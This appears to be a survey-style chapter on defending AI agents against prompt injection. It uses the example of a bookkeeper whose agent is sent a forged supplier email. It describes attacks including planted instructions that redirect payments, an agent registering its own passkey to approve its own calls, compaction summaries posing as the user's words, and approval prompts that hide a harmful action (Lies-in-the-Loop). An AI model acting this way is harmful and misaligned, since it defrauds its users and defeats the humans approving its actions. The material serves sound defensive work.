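4. The gate gets the result in whichever way it registered for. It can keep asking the provider (*poll*), wait for a notification and then ask (*ping*), or have the provider deliver the result (*push*).
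5. If she approved, the gate receives an access token and makes the payment. If she refused or the request expired, it receives an error and blocks the payment.

The bookkeeper's answer goes from her phone to the provider, so the agent can't supply it. But the builder still has to decide whether the agent or the gate is the client, because the client receives the token, and with it the authority to act. If the gate is the client, the agent only learns whether the payment went through.

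To protect against replay, the provider will not redeem the same request identifier twice, but this doesn't limit how often someone can use the resulting token. The provider may also issue a refresh token, which the client can exchange for more access tokens. The gate or the bank therefore has to enforce the limit of one invoice per approval.

Two optional features make the flow harder to abuse. One is a *user code*, a secret that the user must give the client before it can start a request. This stops strangers who know the bookkeeper's email address from filling her phone with prompts. Fernandez and colleagues forbid clients to store the code, and she should not type it into the agent's chat either. The other is a *binding message*, a short text such as a random code that appears on both devices for her to compare. A match shows that both screens concern the same request, but it is not evidence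 that the request is legitimate, because the client supplied the text.

Auth0, which sells identity services, offers CIBA for agents. Its *Asynchronous authorization* describes how the request can carry structured details, so the user sees an amount and a payee instead of a generic prompt. According to Kodathala and colleagues, the system making the request supplies these details, and the user does not sign them.

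By default, Auth0 sends the request as a push notification to an app, which passes the reachability test. Customers can also turn on email, though Auth0 warns that it is more vulnerable to phishing. A more basic problem for the bookkeeper is that her agent can read the mailbox where the email would arrive. The email's link opens in a browser, where she would have to log in before approving. If the agent controls a browser that is already logged in as her, it might be able to approve its own payment, so email may fail the test.

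In 2026 IBM announced a design that combines this flow with its own agents and the YubiKey, a small hardware key made by Yubico. The agents propose actions, and a policy engine decides which can proceed automatically. For the rest, Auth0 sends the responsible person a request such as "Approve $500,000 transfer to Vendor X". For the riskiest actions, that person must also touch their YubiKey. The announcement mentions no customers or test results. The best evidence that any part of the design is in use is that Auth0 sells the approval flow as a product.

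Kaul, an IBM partner who co-wrote Yubico's version of the announcement, says the touch proves that the approver is physically present, and that nobody can replay the approval or manipulate it remotely. A touch is good evidence that somebody was holding the key, but it doesn't show that they read the request. Kaul also suggests requiring approval for transfers above a threshold and for transactions with new counterparties. Harrow's invoice could avoid both rules, since 4,800 dollars may be below the threshold and the company has paid Harrow before. To catch it, the policy would need to treat a new account number as a new counterparty, even when the name is familiar.

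### Registering the approver's device

An approval request sent to the bookkeeper's phone protects the company only if the phone on record is hers. If an attacker can register a device in her name, every later approval from that device will look valid. An agent can do this itself by registering its own passkey for a user who doesn't have one yet and then approving its own calls, which Kodathala and colleagues call *enrolment squatting*.

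They studied the problem with Tamarin, a tool that tries to prove a protocol is secure and produces an attack if it isn't. When they assumed that only the holder of the device could register a user's first passkey, Tamarin verified the properties they wanted, including that no action executes under an approval unless the user approved that action. Without that assumption, four of those properties failed, and Tamarin found the squatting attack. None of the other designs in the study had a registration feature to attack, so nobody has shown how common the weakness is in practice.

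Agent Step-Up closes this gap by requiring a one-time token for a user's first passkey. Somebody has to deliver the token by another route, which must also pass the reachability test. An email to the bookkeeper would fail because her agent reads the same mailbox and could get to the token first. An administrator could hand it to her in person instead.

Other products leave more of this to the customer. Auth0's *User Authorization with CIBA* tells customers to enrol the approver's device for push notifications before they use the flow. If an organisation always requires a second factor, Auth0 prompts users who haven't enrolled to do so at their next login. Whoever completes that login may get to choose the device, and an agent with a browser and the user's saved password could complete it.

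Replacing a lost phone creates the same risk. If the bookkeeper can replace her passkey by clicking a link in an email, anyone who controls the mailbox can do it too, so the original passkey adds little protection. The company should treat adding or replacing an approver's device as an administrative action that the agent can never perform. Each change should be confirmed on an existing device or in person.

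For the company, this means registering the bookkeeper's phone before giving the agent access to the mailbox or the bank, and blocking the agent's machine from the registration page. When the agent later proposes to pay the account ending in 9082, the gate sends the request to her phone, and the thief can't use the email to approve it.

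## Taking permission from the user's own words

Asking the bookkeeper for approval on her phone keeps the thief from interfering with it, but she won't want to be asked about every step the agent takes. The gate can also use her original instruction to the agent, which the thief couldn't have written. Some designs therefore work out what the agent may do from the user's instruction, before the agent reads anything from outside.

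### From a request to a list of permitted calls

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to turn the user's request into a policy, which is a list of rules that each allow or forbid calls to one tool, depending on the call's arguments. The model receives only the request and the tool descriptions, so no email can influence it at this stage. Ordinary code then checks every call the agent makes. It applies the rules that forbid before the rules that allow, and blocks any call that no rule matches. When a call is blocked, the agent gets an error message and can try something else.

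The bookkeeper typed: pay the Harrow Print invoice that came in this week. In a simplified version of Progent's notation, her policy might be:

```
allow search_email when { query match "Harrow" }
allow read_email   when { true }
allow pay          when { payee = "Harrow Print" }
```

With this policy, a planted email can't make the agent forward the inbox or delete a file, because no rule allows those calls. But the policy would let through the payment to the account ending in 9082. The bookkeeper never mentioned an account, so the last rule has no condition on it, and Progent accepts any value for an argument that a rule leaves out. The company can close this gap with a permanent rule, which Progent applies before the rules for the task:

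```
forbid pay when { payee = "Harrow Print" and not (account = "...4417") }
```

The first policy may also be too narrow. If a user tells the agent to work through a to-do list in an email, nobody knows which tools it needs until it has read the list. Progent therefore lets a model propose a new policy after a tool returns a result. Let *A(P)* be the set of calls that a policy *P* allows. A solver, which is a program that settles logical questions exactly, checks whether the new policy *P′* satisfies

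*A(P′) ⊆ A(P)*.

Progent adopts a new policy automatically if it allows nothing that the old one didn't. Any other change is an expansion and needs approval. Shi and colleagues call this property *monotonic confinement*, because the agent's permissions can't grow unless someone approves it.

Monotonic confinement protects only the arguments that the first policy restricted. Suppose the company has no permanent rule and the agent reads the thief's email. The model might then propose allowing payments to Harrow only at the account ending in 9082. The old policy allowed any account, so the change counts as narrowing it and takes effect without anyone's approval.

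With GPT-4o as both the agent and the policy writer, Progent's first policy alone cut attack success on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 2.5%. Policy updates cut it to 1.0% when every expansion was approved automatically, and to zero when a careful human reviewed the expansions. Only 6% of the proposed updates were expansions, so a reviewer would have had little to do. Shi and colleagues left out two attacks that steer the agent towards a different legitimate hotel, because Progent does not try to stop attacks that stay within what the task needs. It also does not stop attacks that only change the agent's written answer.

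The adaptive attacker in *AutoDojo* (2026) succeeded 7.7% of the time against Progent and 52.4% of the time with no defence. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that hostile tool results could lead Progent's update mechanism to relax its own limits. The solver detects any such expansion, but someone still has to refuse it.

*DRIFT* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also plans before the agent reads anything, but its plan includes the order of the tool calls. A model writes the shortest sequence of calls that would complete the task, with a checklist for the arguments of each. DRIFT allows calls that depart from the plan if they only read data. If such a call would change data or contact someone else, a model judges whether it still fits the user's request, and DRIFT asks the user if it doesn't. Another model checks what the tools return and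 removes any instructions that conflict with the request.

Li and colleagues added these parts one at a time, using GPT-4o-mini on AgentDojo:

| Defence | Attack success | Benign tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.7% | 63.6% |
| Fixed plan | 2.1% | 43.2% |
| Plan that can change | 5.4% | 58.5% |
| Plan that can change, with conflicting instructions removed | 1.4% | 57.3% |

The fixed plan blocked most attacks but also a lot of legitimate work, mainly on tasks that took three or more tool calls. Letting the plan change recovered most of that work. The model that judges departures from the plan receives the request and the sequence of calls but not the tools' output, so an injection has little chance of influencing it. Still, DRIFT relies on that model's judgement and has no equivalent of Progent's solver.

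### One policy for the session, or one for each request

The bookkeeper will give her agent more than one task in a day. Progent's own integrations write one policy per session, and a policy written for the first task rarely suits the second. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (Fei, Fei et al., 2026) measured this in 60 two-task AgentDojo sessions without attacks, with GPT-4o-mini as the agent and GPT-4o writing the policies. The agent completed the second task in 7 of the 60 sessions when the policy was frozen at the first request, and in 41 when Progent wrote a new policy for each request.

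Writing a new policy for each request is clearly more useful than freezing one at the first request, but the gate then has to find the user's latest request in a conversation that may be very long. Fei and colleagues found that it can easily read the wrong text. They had modified Progent to write a policy per request, and a frozen policy wouldn't fail this way. But any product that judges actions against the user's latest message could have the same problem.

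### When a summary takes the user's place

A model can process only a limited amount of text at once. When a session approaches that limit, the *harness* (the software that runs the agent and manages its conversation) has a model summarise the earlier turns and continues from the summary. This is called *compaction*. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, inserts the summary into the conversation as a message from the user, and so does OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, when it compacts locally.

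Fei and colleagues recorded 1,108 automatic compactions, 100 in Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5 and 1,008 in Codex with GPT-6.1 Sol. In all of them, the summary took the place of the user's latest message. They lowered the limits to make sessions compact often, so the count doesn't indicate how often people will meet the problem. The code of eight other harnesses puts the summary in the same place.

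In their example, a user asks a banking agent what she spent in March. One of the transactions contains planted text that tells the agent to pay the attacker. Progent blocks the transfer because the user asked only about her spending. When the session is compacted, the summary lists the blocked transfer as unfinished work. The policy writer treats the summary as the user's request and permits one transfer, to the attacker. This happens because the harness presents a model's account of the conversation as the user's own words, not because the summariser or the policy writer malfunctions.

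Fei and colleagues tested whether the summary's position was responsible by putting different texts in the user's place and keeping everything else the same. They used 15 task-attack pairs from AgentDojo's banking suite. GPT-4o-mini was both the agent and the summariser, and GPT-4o wrote the policies. The user's follow-up message was "Please continue from where we left off". A policy *expands* if it permits a new state-changing tool or a new argument value. It *names* the attacker if it contains the attacker's account, and it *admits* the attack if it would allow the attacker's call.

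| Text the policy writer took as the request | Expands | Names the attacker | Admits the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| The follow-up alone | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| The user's request, restated | 5 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| The summary with the injection removed | 9 of 16 | 0 of 16 | Not scored |
| The full summary | 21 of 30 | 16 of 30 | 17 of 30 |
| The follow-up, with the summary as a tool result | 0 of 28 | 0 of 28 | 0 of 28 |

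The identical summary changed no policy when it appeared as a tool result, but usually expanded the policy when it appeared where the user's message would go. In that position, it expanded the policy in more than half of the cases even without the injected text. In a separate comparison over 100 pairs, attacks after compaction succeeded in 31 cases with Progent and 33 with no defence, so Progent gave almost no protection.

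### A payee the user had already stated

GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5 are much more careful summarisers than GPT-4o-mini. They kept the attacker's account or address in 220 summaries and marked it as suspicious in 219 of them. In the banking tasks, the resulting policies almost never named it.

Those were planted instructions, but the attacker can write plain data instead. In a test by Fei and colleagues, a user gives her landlord's correct account number and asks what a notice says. The attacker wrote the notice, which contains a different account number and no instruction. After the session is compacted into a summary, she asks the agent to pay this month's rent. GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5 wrote 320 summaries of such sessions, following the summarising instructions that Claude Code and Codex use.

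When GPT-4o wrote the policy from the summary, the policy allowed the attacker's account in 290 of the 320 cases (91%). When GPT-5.5 wrote it, the policy allowed the account in 189 cases (59%). When either model worked from the user's own messages instead, none of its 80 policies allowed the account. Fei and colleagues then ran GPT-5.4-mini as the agent in 80 sessions under policies written from summaries, and it completed the transfer to the attacker in 33.

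The bookkeeper could easily end up in the same position. Suppose she types in the morning that Harrow's account ends in 4417, and asks what the supplier's latest email says. In the afternoon, after a compaction, she types "pay Harrow's invoice". She has already said which account to use, but the summary may list both the account she gave and one from the email, and the policy writer has no reliable way to tell which came from her.

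Other simple repairs have their own problems:

- **Leaving account numbers out of summaries.** A policy writer that sees no recipient may leave the recipient open. With summarising instructions designed to suppress such details, the policy still admitted the attacker's transfer in 41% of banking episodes.
- **Moving the summary out of the user's place.** The policy writer then sees only the latest message. In the rent sessions, a policy written from that message alone left the recipient open every time.
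- **Filtering out injections before the summary.** DRIFT does this, and its permissions expanded in only 1 of 20 episodes. But its filter looks for instructions that conflict with the request, and the email about Harrow's new account may contain none.

Fei and colleagues also prove a limit on how well any authoriser can tell forged records from genuine ones by their text alone, so the system has to track who wrote each record.

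In October 2026 OpenAI made a change of this kind to Guardian, the Codex reviewer that checks calls with side effects against what the user authorised. The change made Guardian attribute summaries to the assistant. When Fei and colleagues edited saved summaries to list a payment to the attacker as the user's pending request, the version from before the change approved the payment in 5 of 33 trials, and the later version never approved it.

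### The witnessed-request gate

Fei and colleagues propose giving the agent and the policy writer different inputs. The agent reads the summary, because it needs to know what has happened, while the policy writer reads only what the user typed. They want a property they call *request integrity*, which requires that after a compaction the policy writer receives either every authenticated message of the session so far, byte for byte and in order, or nothing. The operator can also include the output of tools it trusts.

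Their *witnessed-request gate* enforces this in four steps:

1. **Tag each message on arrival.** Trusted code computes a message authentication code over the session's identifier, the message's number *i*, its origin and its exact text. This tag is the message's *witness*.
2. **Carry the messages verbatim.** At each compaction, a trusted component called the packager copies the tagged messages unchanged. A model may summarise everything else for the agent.
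3. **Commit to the list.** The packager computes another tag over the full ordered list, together with the session's identifier, the number of the compaction and the number of messages *m*.
4. **Check before writing a policy.** The gate verifies all the tags, confirms that the messages run from 1 to *m* in order, and confirms that *m* equals the number of messages tagged so far. It accepts each compaction number only once.

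If any check fails, the gate installs an empty policy, which permits no calls. So an attacker who tampers with the records can block a payment but can't redirect it.

Fei and colleagues prove that removing any one of the main checks lets through an attack that the remaining checks miss. The bookkeeper might first write "pay Harrow's invoice to the account ending in 4417" and then "hold off until I've phoned them".

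- Without the tags on individual messages, the gate could accept a message she never sent.
- Without the commitment to order, it could accept the two messages reversed, which would make the instruction to pay her latest one. It could also accept a second copy of the first message in place of the second.
- Without the check on completeness, it could accept a list that stops at the first message, and the policy would permit a payment she has put on hold.

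The agent must not have access to the keys and counters, which may require a sandbox if the agent runs code on the same machine. If the harness keeps the user's messages in a store the agent can't write to, the gate can read them from there and doesn't need the tags. The tags are for records that pass through files the agent could change, such as a saved session. Checking the tags took between 0.25 and 0.40 milliseconds per request.

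### How well the gate works

Fei and colleagues replayed 40 attacked AgentDojo episodes after a compaction, again with GPT-4o-mini as the agent and GPT-4o as the policy writer.

| Source of the policy | What the agent read | Policies naming the attacker | Attacks completed | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | Summary as a user message | 18 | 7 | 9 |
| Latest message only | Summary as a tool result | 0 | 0 | 18 |
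| Gate | Summary as a user message | 0 | 0 | 13 |
| Gate | Summary as a tool result | 0 | 0 | 19 |
| Gate | The user's messages only | 0 | 1 | 26 |
| Request, with no compaction | Full conversation | 1 | 2 | 27 |

No attack got past the gate when the agent read the summary. One attack succeeded when the agent read only the user's messages, and it had also succeeded without compaction.

In these episodes, the gate did hardly better than moving the summary into a tool result, which also stopped every attack, with only one fewer task completed. The rent sessions are stronger evidence for the gate. In those sessions, the latest message alone did not specify the recipient, but the gate also gave the policy writer the earlier message with the landlord's account. In the 80 sessions with GPT-5.4-mini as the agent, the gate blocked all 34 of the agent's attempts to pay the attacker.

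Fei and colleagues also ran eight attacks on the gate itself, each on 76 banking transcripts. The attacks copied, reordered, dropped or altered the stored records. In all 608 trials, the policy writer received either exactly the user's messages or nothing. The attacker never had the keys, so the result is mainly evidence that the code follows the design.

For comparison, they built a filter modelled on OpenAI's rule for Codex, which accepts user messages unless their labels mark them as summaries. In all 40 replayed episodes, the filter gave the policy writer the same text as the gate did. But when records had passed through a file the agent could write to, the filter, unlike the gate, accepted old messages replayed as new ones. A company whose harness keeps everything in one process may therefore get most of the benefit from the simpler filter. Nobody has yet reported results for the gate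 inside a production harness.

### What the user's words leave open

The gate treats everything in the user's message as the user's own words, including pasted text. If the bookkeeper copies the email about Harrow's new account into the chat and adds "please pay this", the account ending in 9082 gets a valid tag. The company could ask staff to attach outside text as a file, which the gate would leave untagged, but people in a hurry will still paste it into the chat.

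A more common problem is that users leave details out. In the 40 replayed episodes, up to 6 of the gate's policies would have allowed the attacker's call because the user's request didn't specify the recipient. Fei and colleagues also tried a version of the rent sessions in which the user told the agent to follow the payment instructions in the notice. GPT-5.5, working only from the user's messages, wrote policies that allowed the attacker's account in 8 of 80 cases. When the user relies on a document to supply a value, the gate can protect that value only by authenticating the document's source.

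One way to handle such values is to require the user to name their source. *ToolFence* (2026) has a model judge each call against the user's request. Every argument carries a label showing whether it came from the user, a particular tool or the agent's model. A value from a tool generally counts as authorised only if the user asked the agent to get it from that tool. If the bookkeeper had typed "pay Harrow's invoice to the account in our records", her words would support the account ending in 4417 and not the one in the email. She actually asked only for the invoice to be paid, so the gate can take the payee from her request but needs another authority for the account number.

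## Tracing where an action's details came from, and when that fails

The bookkeeper's request named Harrow but no account, so the gate needs to check where the agent got the account number for its proposed payment. *Provenance* is the record of which sources a value came from or was influenced by. A gate can store this record outside the model as integrity labels.

### Label, combine, check

The method works like this:

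1. When a tool returns data, ordinary code labels it by its source. The company might mark the bookkeeper's messages and its accounting records as *trusted* and the contents of the inbox as *untrusted*.
2. When a program or a model makes a new value out of old ones, the new value takes the lowest label among them. If *z* is made from *x* and *y*, then *label(z) = min(label(x), label(y))*, where untrusted is lower than trusted.
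3. When the agent proposes a call, the gate compares the labels on its details with the policy for that tool.

For the Harrow payment, the labels would be:

| Detail | Where it came from | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Payee, Harrow Print | The bookkeeper's request | Trusted |
| Account ending in 4417 | Accounting records | Trusted |
| Account ending in 9082 | The later email | Untrusted |
| 4,800 dollars | The invoice, which came by email | Untrusted |

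A policy that requires a trusted account number blocks the payment to 9082 and allows the one to 4417, without the gate having to interpret the email. A stricter policy that requires every detail to be trusted blocks both payments, because the amount also came from the inbox.

In an ordinary agent, however, the labels don't reach the gate in this form, because the model reads the request, the records, the invoice and the email together and then writes the whole call itself. Anything it writes could depend on anything it has read, so the second step marks the entire call as untrusted, including the account ending in 4417, which the model copied correctly from the records.

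### Keeping untrusted text away from the planner

Two designs from 2025, FIDES and CaMeL, avoid this by never showing the untrusted text to the planning model. Both use the *dual LLM* pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023. One model plans and calls tools, while a second, *quarantined* model reads untrusted text but has no tools. Software stores the untrusted text in named variables, and the planner works with the names.

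FIDES comes from Microsoft, where Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe a planner that would handle the invoice roughly as follows:

1. The planner searches the inbox for Harrow's invoice. The software puts the text of the emails into variables labelled untrusted and shows the planner only their names.
2. The planner asks the quarantined model for the total due. The answer goes into another untrusted variable, `#total`.
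3. The planner looks up Harrow in the accounting records. It can read the account number directly because the records are trusted.
4. The planner proposes `pay(payee="Harrow Print", account="...4417", amount=#total)`. The software fills in the amount and checks the label on each argument, and also the label on the decision to make the call.

The planner never reads the email about the new bank, so the email can't make it use a different account. The email might still cause the quarantined model to extract the wrong details, but whatever that model extracts stays labelled untrusted.

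Some tasks, such as working through an emailed to-do list, can't be planned until the planner reads the untrusted text. FIDES lets the planner open the variable, but its context then becomes untrusted and the policy blocks most consequential calls. A less disruptive option is to limit the quarantined model to a fixed form of answer, such as yes or no. FIDES records this form in the label, and a policy can accept an untrusted yes or no where it would refuse free text, because the attacker controls only one bit, though that bit can still do damage if the question is whether to pay.

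CaMeL, whose authors include two of the researchers behind AgentDojo, fixes the plan more firmly. A model turns the user's request into a complete program before the agent reads anything untrusted. A simplified program for the bookkeeper might be:

```
invoice = find_email("Harrow Print invoice")
amount  = extract(invoice, "total due")
account = supplier_record("Harrow Print").account
pay("Harrow Print", account, amount)
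```

An interpreter runs the program and labels every value. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) writes CaMeL's label as a pair of sets, one for the sources that have tainted the value and one for the components that may read it. Here, the label on `amount` would list the inbox, and the label on `account` would list only trusted sources. *SPA* (2026) notes that CaMeL checks these labels against a policy for each tool, so the company could require the account number to come from its own records.

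### What this costs in finished work

Costa and colleagues measured how many AgentDojo tasks a GPT-4o agent completed with no attack present, averaged over five runs. The middle column gives the results for an ordinary agent whose whole context carries one label.

| AgentDojo setting | No defence | One label for the whole context | FIDES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
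| Bank | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Both forms of labelling stopped every attack that broke the policy, while 152 attacks succeeded against the undefended agent. These counts follow a manual review because AgentDojo's scoring code had counted some blocked or permitted actions as successful attacks.

FIDES fails many of the bank tasks by design, because they require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy forbids. In other tasks, the planner mixed up its variables or made needless calls. A better model makes fewer of these mistakes. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of travel tasks instead of 41%.

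*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes Prudentia, an agent Microsoft later built on top of FIDES. Prudentia gives its planner information about the labels and policies so that the planner can avoid steps the gate would block. On AgentDojo, it improved on FIDES's completion rate without human help by up to 9% and reduced the number of approvals needed by a factor of up to 1.9.

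Kolluri and colleagues also object that studies tend to compare a labelled agent that gets no human approvals with an undefended agent that acts as if a person had approved everything. Real products often ask the user before taking a consequential action, so using labels to clear some of these actions saves people work. This objection is fair for a company that already reviews its payments.

CaMeL has reduced task completion more. In Hempel and colleagues' tests, it completed less than half as many benign tasks as the undefended agent. Some of this loss is due to CaMeL's particular design. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) describes ELBA, which lets a helper model call tools and restricts it only after it has read untrusted data. ELBA completed roughly twice as many Slack tasks as CaMeL with policies enforced.

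The hardest test so far uses tasks whose plan has to change as they run. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) contains 60 such tasks. For example, the agent might reach a checkout page and learn that it has to log in first. CaMeL completed none of the tasks with any of the four models in the main comparison. Without a defence, the same models completed between 10% and 60%. This weakness mostly went unnoticed in AgentDojo because only 6 of its 97 tasks need a plan that changes. The four models are old, but a newer one would have the same difficulty, since no model can write a program around facts it hasn't learned yet.

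The zero may still overstate the problem. *AutoDojo* left CaMeL out of its own AgentDyn runs because CaMeL needs extensive policies for each set of tools, so the policies may account for some of the failures. The AgentDyn tests also instructed agents not to ask the user for confirmation, which ruled out one way of completing a blocked task. The tests did not include FIDES, which can open a variable partway through a task but would then lose access to most consequential tools, so it would probably perform poorly as well.

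### How provenance gets lost

CaMeL and FIDES can trace a value because software carries it from one tool to the next. Most agents give everything to one model, and the trace is lost there. If the model reads an invoice and an email and writes one sentence about both, the sentence contains no record of either source. The gate can compare the agent's values with its sources, as KAIROS does, but a reworded value no longer matches. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) lists deciding which parts of a context to label separately as an open challenge, because the model processes the whole context as one stream.

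Memory and summaries lose labels more simply, when the software saves the text without them. Suppose the agent reads the thief's email on Monday and writes "Harrow's account ends in 9082" in its notes. On Friday it reads the notes as its own work. Compaction caused the same loss when it presented a summary as if it came from the user. Santos-Grueiro therefore requires summaries, memory entries and automatic repairs to badly formatted calls to stay marked as untrusted if anything untrusted went into them.

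Another approach is to look inside the model for signs of which inputs it used. *Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this with *attention*, the operation by which a language model draws on earlier words when it computes later ones. In a standard model, nothing else carries information between positions in the text. The paper proves that an input with no attention path to the output can't affect it, at least for small changes to the input. In practice, however, the model attends to every input a little. It can also attend closely to an input it doesn't use and only slightly to one that decides the answer.

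Sightline learns from labelled examples which patterns of attention indicate real use. When Xu and colleagues set it to miss about 1% of real influences, it removed 44% to 66% of the unnecessary labels that the lowest-label rule would add. In a test on an agent, it removed about half of them, and no attack got past the integrity policy.

Companies that sell access to a model usually expose its text but not its attention. Sightline works around this by running an open model over the recorded prompt and output, which worked about as well in the tests. The 1% figure is an average, though, and assumes that new inputs resemble those used to set the threshold. A thief can write inputs that don't, so this evidence alone is a weak basis for releasing a payment.

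Some values have no source because the model misread or invented them. *Hallucination as Exploit* (Zhang, Zheng and Yang, 2026) studies agents that act on screenshots and documents, where a wrong invoice field can trigger an action without any planted command. Labels don't catch these errors. If the agent has read only trusted records and makes up an account number, the lowest-label rule marks the number as trusted. The label means that no outsider influenced the number, but the number can still be wrong.

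Zhang and colleagues have separate checkers read the page and certify each fact that an action depends on, and their gate ignores the model's own statements about those facts. They audited 500 tasks for unsupported claims that mattered to an action. All of those claims led to unsafe actions with no defence, 49.6% did with only a safety prompt, and none did with the certificates. Such a checker would notice if the agent had misread 4417 as 4471. But it would also confirm that 9082 appears in the thief's email, so the certificate has to record the source and how far the company trusts it.

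### Where the characters came from and what chose them

An attacker can control which value an agent uses even when the value itself comes from a trusted source. In Santos-Grueiro's example, the agent takes a tool's name from a trusted list, but it picks that tool because of text an outsider wrote. Tracing only where the name's characters came from would mark it as trusted. His design instead tracks what influenced the choice, so it treats the name as untrusted.

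The decision to act needs the same treatment. Suppose the agent has already paid Harrow at the account ending in 4417. A planted email then claims that the invoice is overdue, and the agent pays it again. The email caused the second payment without changing any of its details, so the payee and account still match the company's records and the amount still matches the invoice. Santos-Grueiro therefore keeps a separate record of what influenced each protected field, and another of what influenced whether, when and how many times to make the call.

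Costa and colleagues prove that FIDES controls direct flows, in which a value is copied or computed from another. The proof doesn't cover what an observer could learn from the agent's choice of tools. They argue that covering this too would be very restrictive, because it would essentially mean banning any call that writes public data after one that may have read secrets.

### Treating everything as untrusted

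If the gate can't establish where a value came from, it is safest to treat the value as untrusted. Santos-Grueiro's gate rejects a protected field whose provenance is unknown, out of date or ambiguous, so a thief can't get a payment approved by destroying the provenance record.

Ordinary work also mixes sources. Nearly every invoice comes from outside the company, so a gate that treats everything the agent writes after opening one as untrusted would block nearly every payment. In the bank results above, completion fell from 98.8% to 37.5%. Better tracking would recover only part of such a loss. In calls from 2,103 groups of related open-source code repositories, Xu and colleagues found that only 12–14% of inputs had no effect on the model's output, so most of the labels that spread through a call are correct.

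Labels also build up over a long task, which researchers call *label creep*. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated it in groups of agents that remember everything they have seen. They marked some tool calls as sensitive and counted how many calls introduced a restrictive label or ran under one. That number fell when agents could pass data directly to each other, when more agents shared the work, and when only certain agents had the sensitive tools. But labels kept spreading even in the best arrangement. The simulation used no language models, so it shows how the rule behaves but can't be used to predict the loss in a real product.

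The company could follow this advice by giving one agent access to the inbox and another access to the bank account. A planted email would then never reach the paying agent directly. But the paying agent still needs the amount on the invoice, which arrives labelled as untrusted.

### What no reader can tell from the text

Fei and colleagues prove a limit on how well even a very good model can judge whether an email is genuine by reading it. The limit holds for any authoriser whose only information about who wrote each part of its input is the text itself.

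Let *t* be everything the authoriser reads, including an invoice that gives an account number. Let *L(t)* be the probability of that text when the real supplier wrote the invoice, and *F(t)* its probability when a forger did. After reading *t*, the authoriser accepts the account number with probability *g(t)*, which lies between 0 and 1. Its acceptance rates for genuine and forged invoices are then

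*p_L = Σ g(t) L(t)* and *p_F = Σ g(t) F(t)*.

The *total variation distance*, *d*, measures how different the two kinds of text are. It is the sum of *L(t) − F(t)* over all the texts that are likelier to be genuine than forged. It is 0 if the two kinds are statistically identical and 1 if they never overlap. The bound is *p_L − p_F ≤ d*, and the proof takes two lines:

*p_L − p_F = Σ g(t) (L(t) − F(t))*

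*≤ Σ (L(t) − F(t)) over texts where L(t) > F(t) = d.*

The second line holds because *g(t)* is at most 1 where the difference is positive and at least 0 where it is negative.

Suppose forged Harrow invoices are at distance 0.1 from genuine ones. If the authoriser accepts 90% of genuine invoices, it must accept at least 80% of forged ones:

*p_F ≥ 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8.*

Making the authoriser stricter doesn't help much. To accept no more than 1% of forged invoices, it could accept at most 11% of genuine ones, and staff would have to handle the remaining 89% or more by hand.

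We can't tell from the bound how large the distance is in practice. A careful reader may easily spot a clumsy forgery, but a forger who has seen a real Harrow invoice can copy its layout and tone and add a plausible account number. If the copy is good enough to bring the distance to zero, and nothing else in the input depends on who wrote the invoice, every such authoriser accepts forged invoices exactly as often as genuine ones.

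This also explains why the models in the compaction experiments flagged planted instructions but let planted account numbers through. A command addressed to an AI system stands out in a supplier's invoice because it doesn't belong there, whereas an account number is expected.

The proof applies to human authorisers as well as models, so even an experienced colleague who sees only the same text is under the same limit. Labels that separate the user's messages from tool results don't remove this limit, because the genuine invoice and the forged one arrive through the same tool.

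Better reading of the email therefore can't replace provenance. The company needs evidence that the thief couldn't fake by writing it in the email. It can authenticate the source, for example by having its mail server check that the message came from Harrow's domain, though this fails if the thief has broken into Harrow's mailbox. It can also use *promotion*, an explicit, checked step that gives an untrusted value authority for a stated use. For example, someone could phone Harrow on the old number and then approve the new account for Harrow's invoices. If neither is possible, the gate can ask the bookkeeper to approve this exact payment of 4,800 dollars to the account ending in 9082.

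## Showing the approver the real action

The thief can't reach the bookkeeper's phone, but her approval protects the company only if she can see what she is approving. Suppose the gate lets the agent write the request. The agent has taken the new account number from the email and sends her this: "Pay Harrow Print's invoice for 4,800 dollars, as you asked." Nothing in the message is false, but it leaves out the account number. She would probably approve it, and the money would go to the account ending in 9082.

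She would have approved only a sentence about the call that the gate executes. *Trusted rendering* fixes this by showing the approver a description that trusted code computes from the real action.

### How a description misleads

An agent under an attacker's control can deceive the approver. *What You Approve Is What Executes* (Weng, 2026) discusses one such attack on coding agents, which the security firm Checkmarx named Lies-in-the-Loop. The agent makes a harmful command sound harmless in its summary, or adds so much harmless text that the dangerous part is pushed off the screen. According to Weng, Checkmarx told vendors about the attack, but they considered it outside the threats they defend against.

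Irshad and colleagues, who designed the Verifiable Action Card, express the problem in symbols. Let *θ(a)* be the true parameters of an action *a*, such as its recipient and amount, and let *σ* be the description the user sees. Most approval prompts compute

*σ = f(ℓ, m)*,

where *ℓ* is a label from the web page and *m* is text from the model. An attacker can influence both, so the description can look harmless when the parameters are not. A safe prompt computes

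*σ = g(θ(a), I)*,

where *I* is the user's own instruction. The attacker can still change the action, but the change then appears in the description.

### What you see is what you sign

This problem arose earlier with digital signatures. Software computes a signature from the bytes of a file, but the signer reads the file on a screen, which may show something else. The principle *what you see is what you sign* requires what is shown to match what is signed. Hardware wallets, small devices that hold cryptocurrency keys, apply this principle by having their own screen, which the attached computer can't alter. European rules for remote payments similarly require the payer to see the amount and the payee while authenticating, as Kodathala and colleagues point out.

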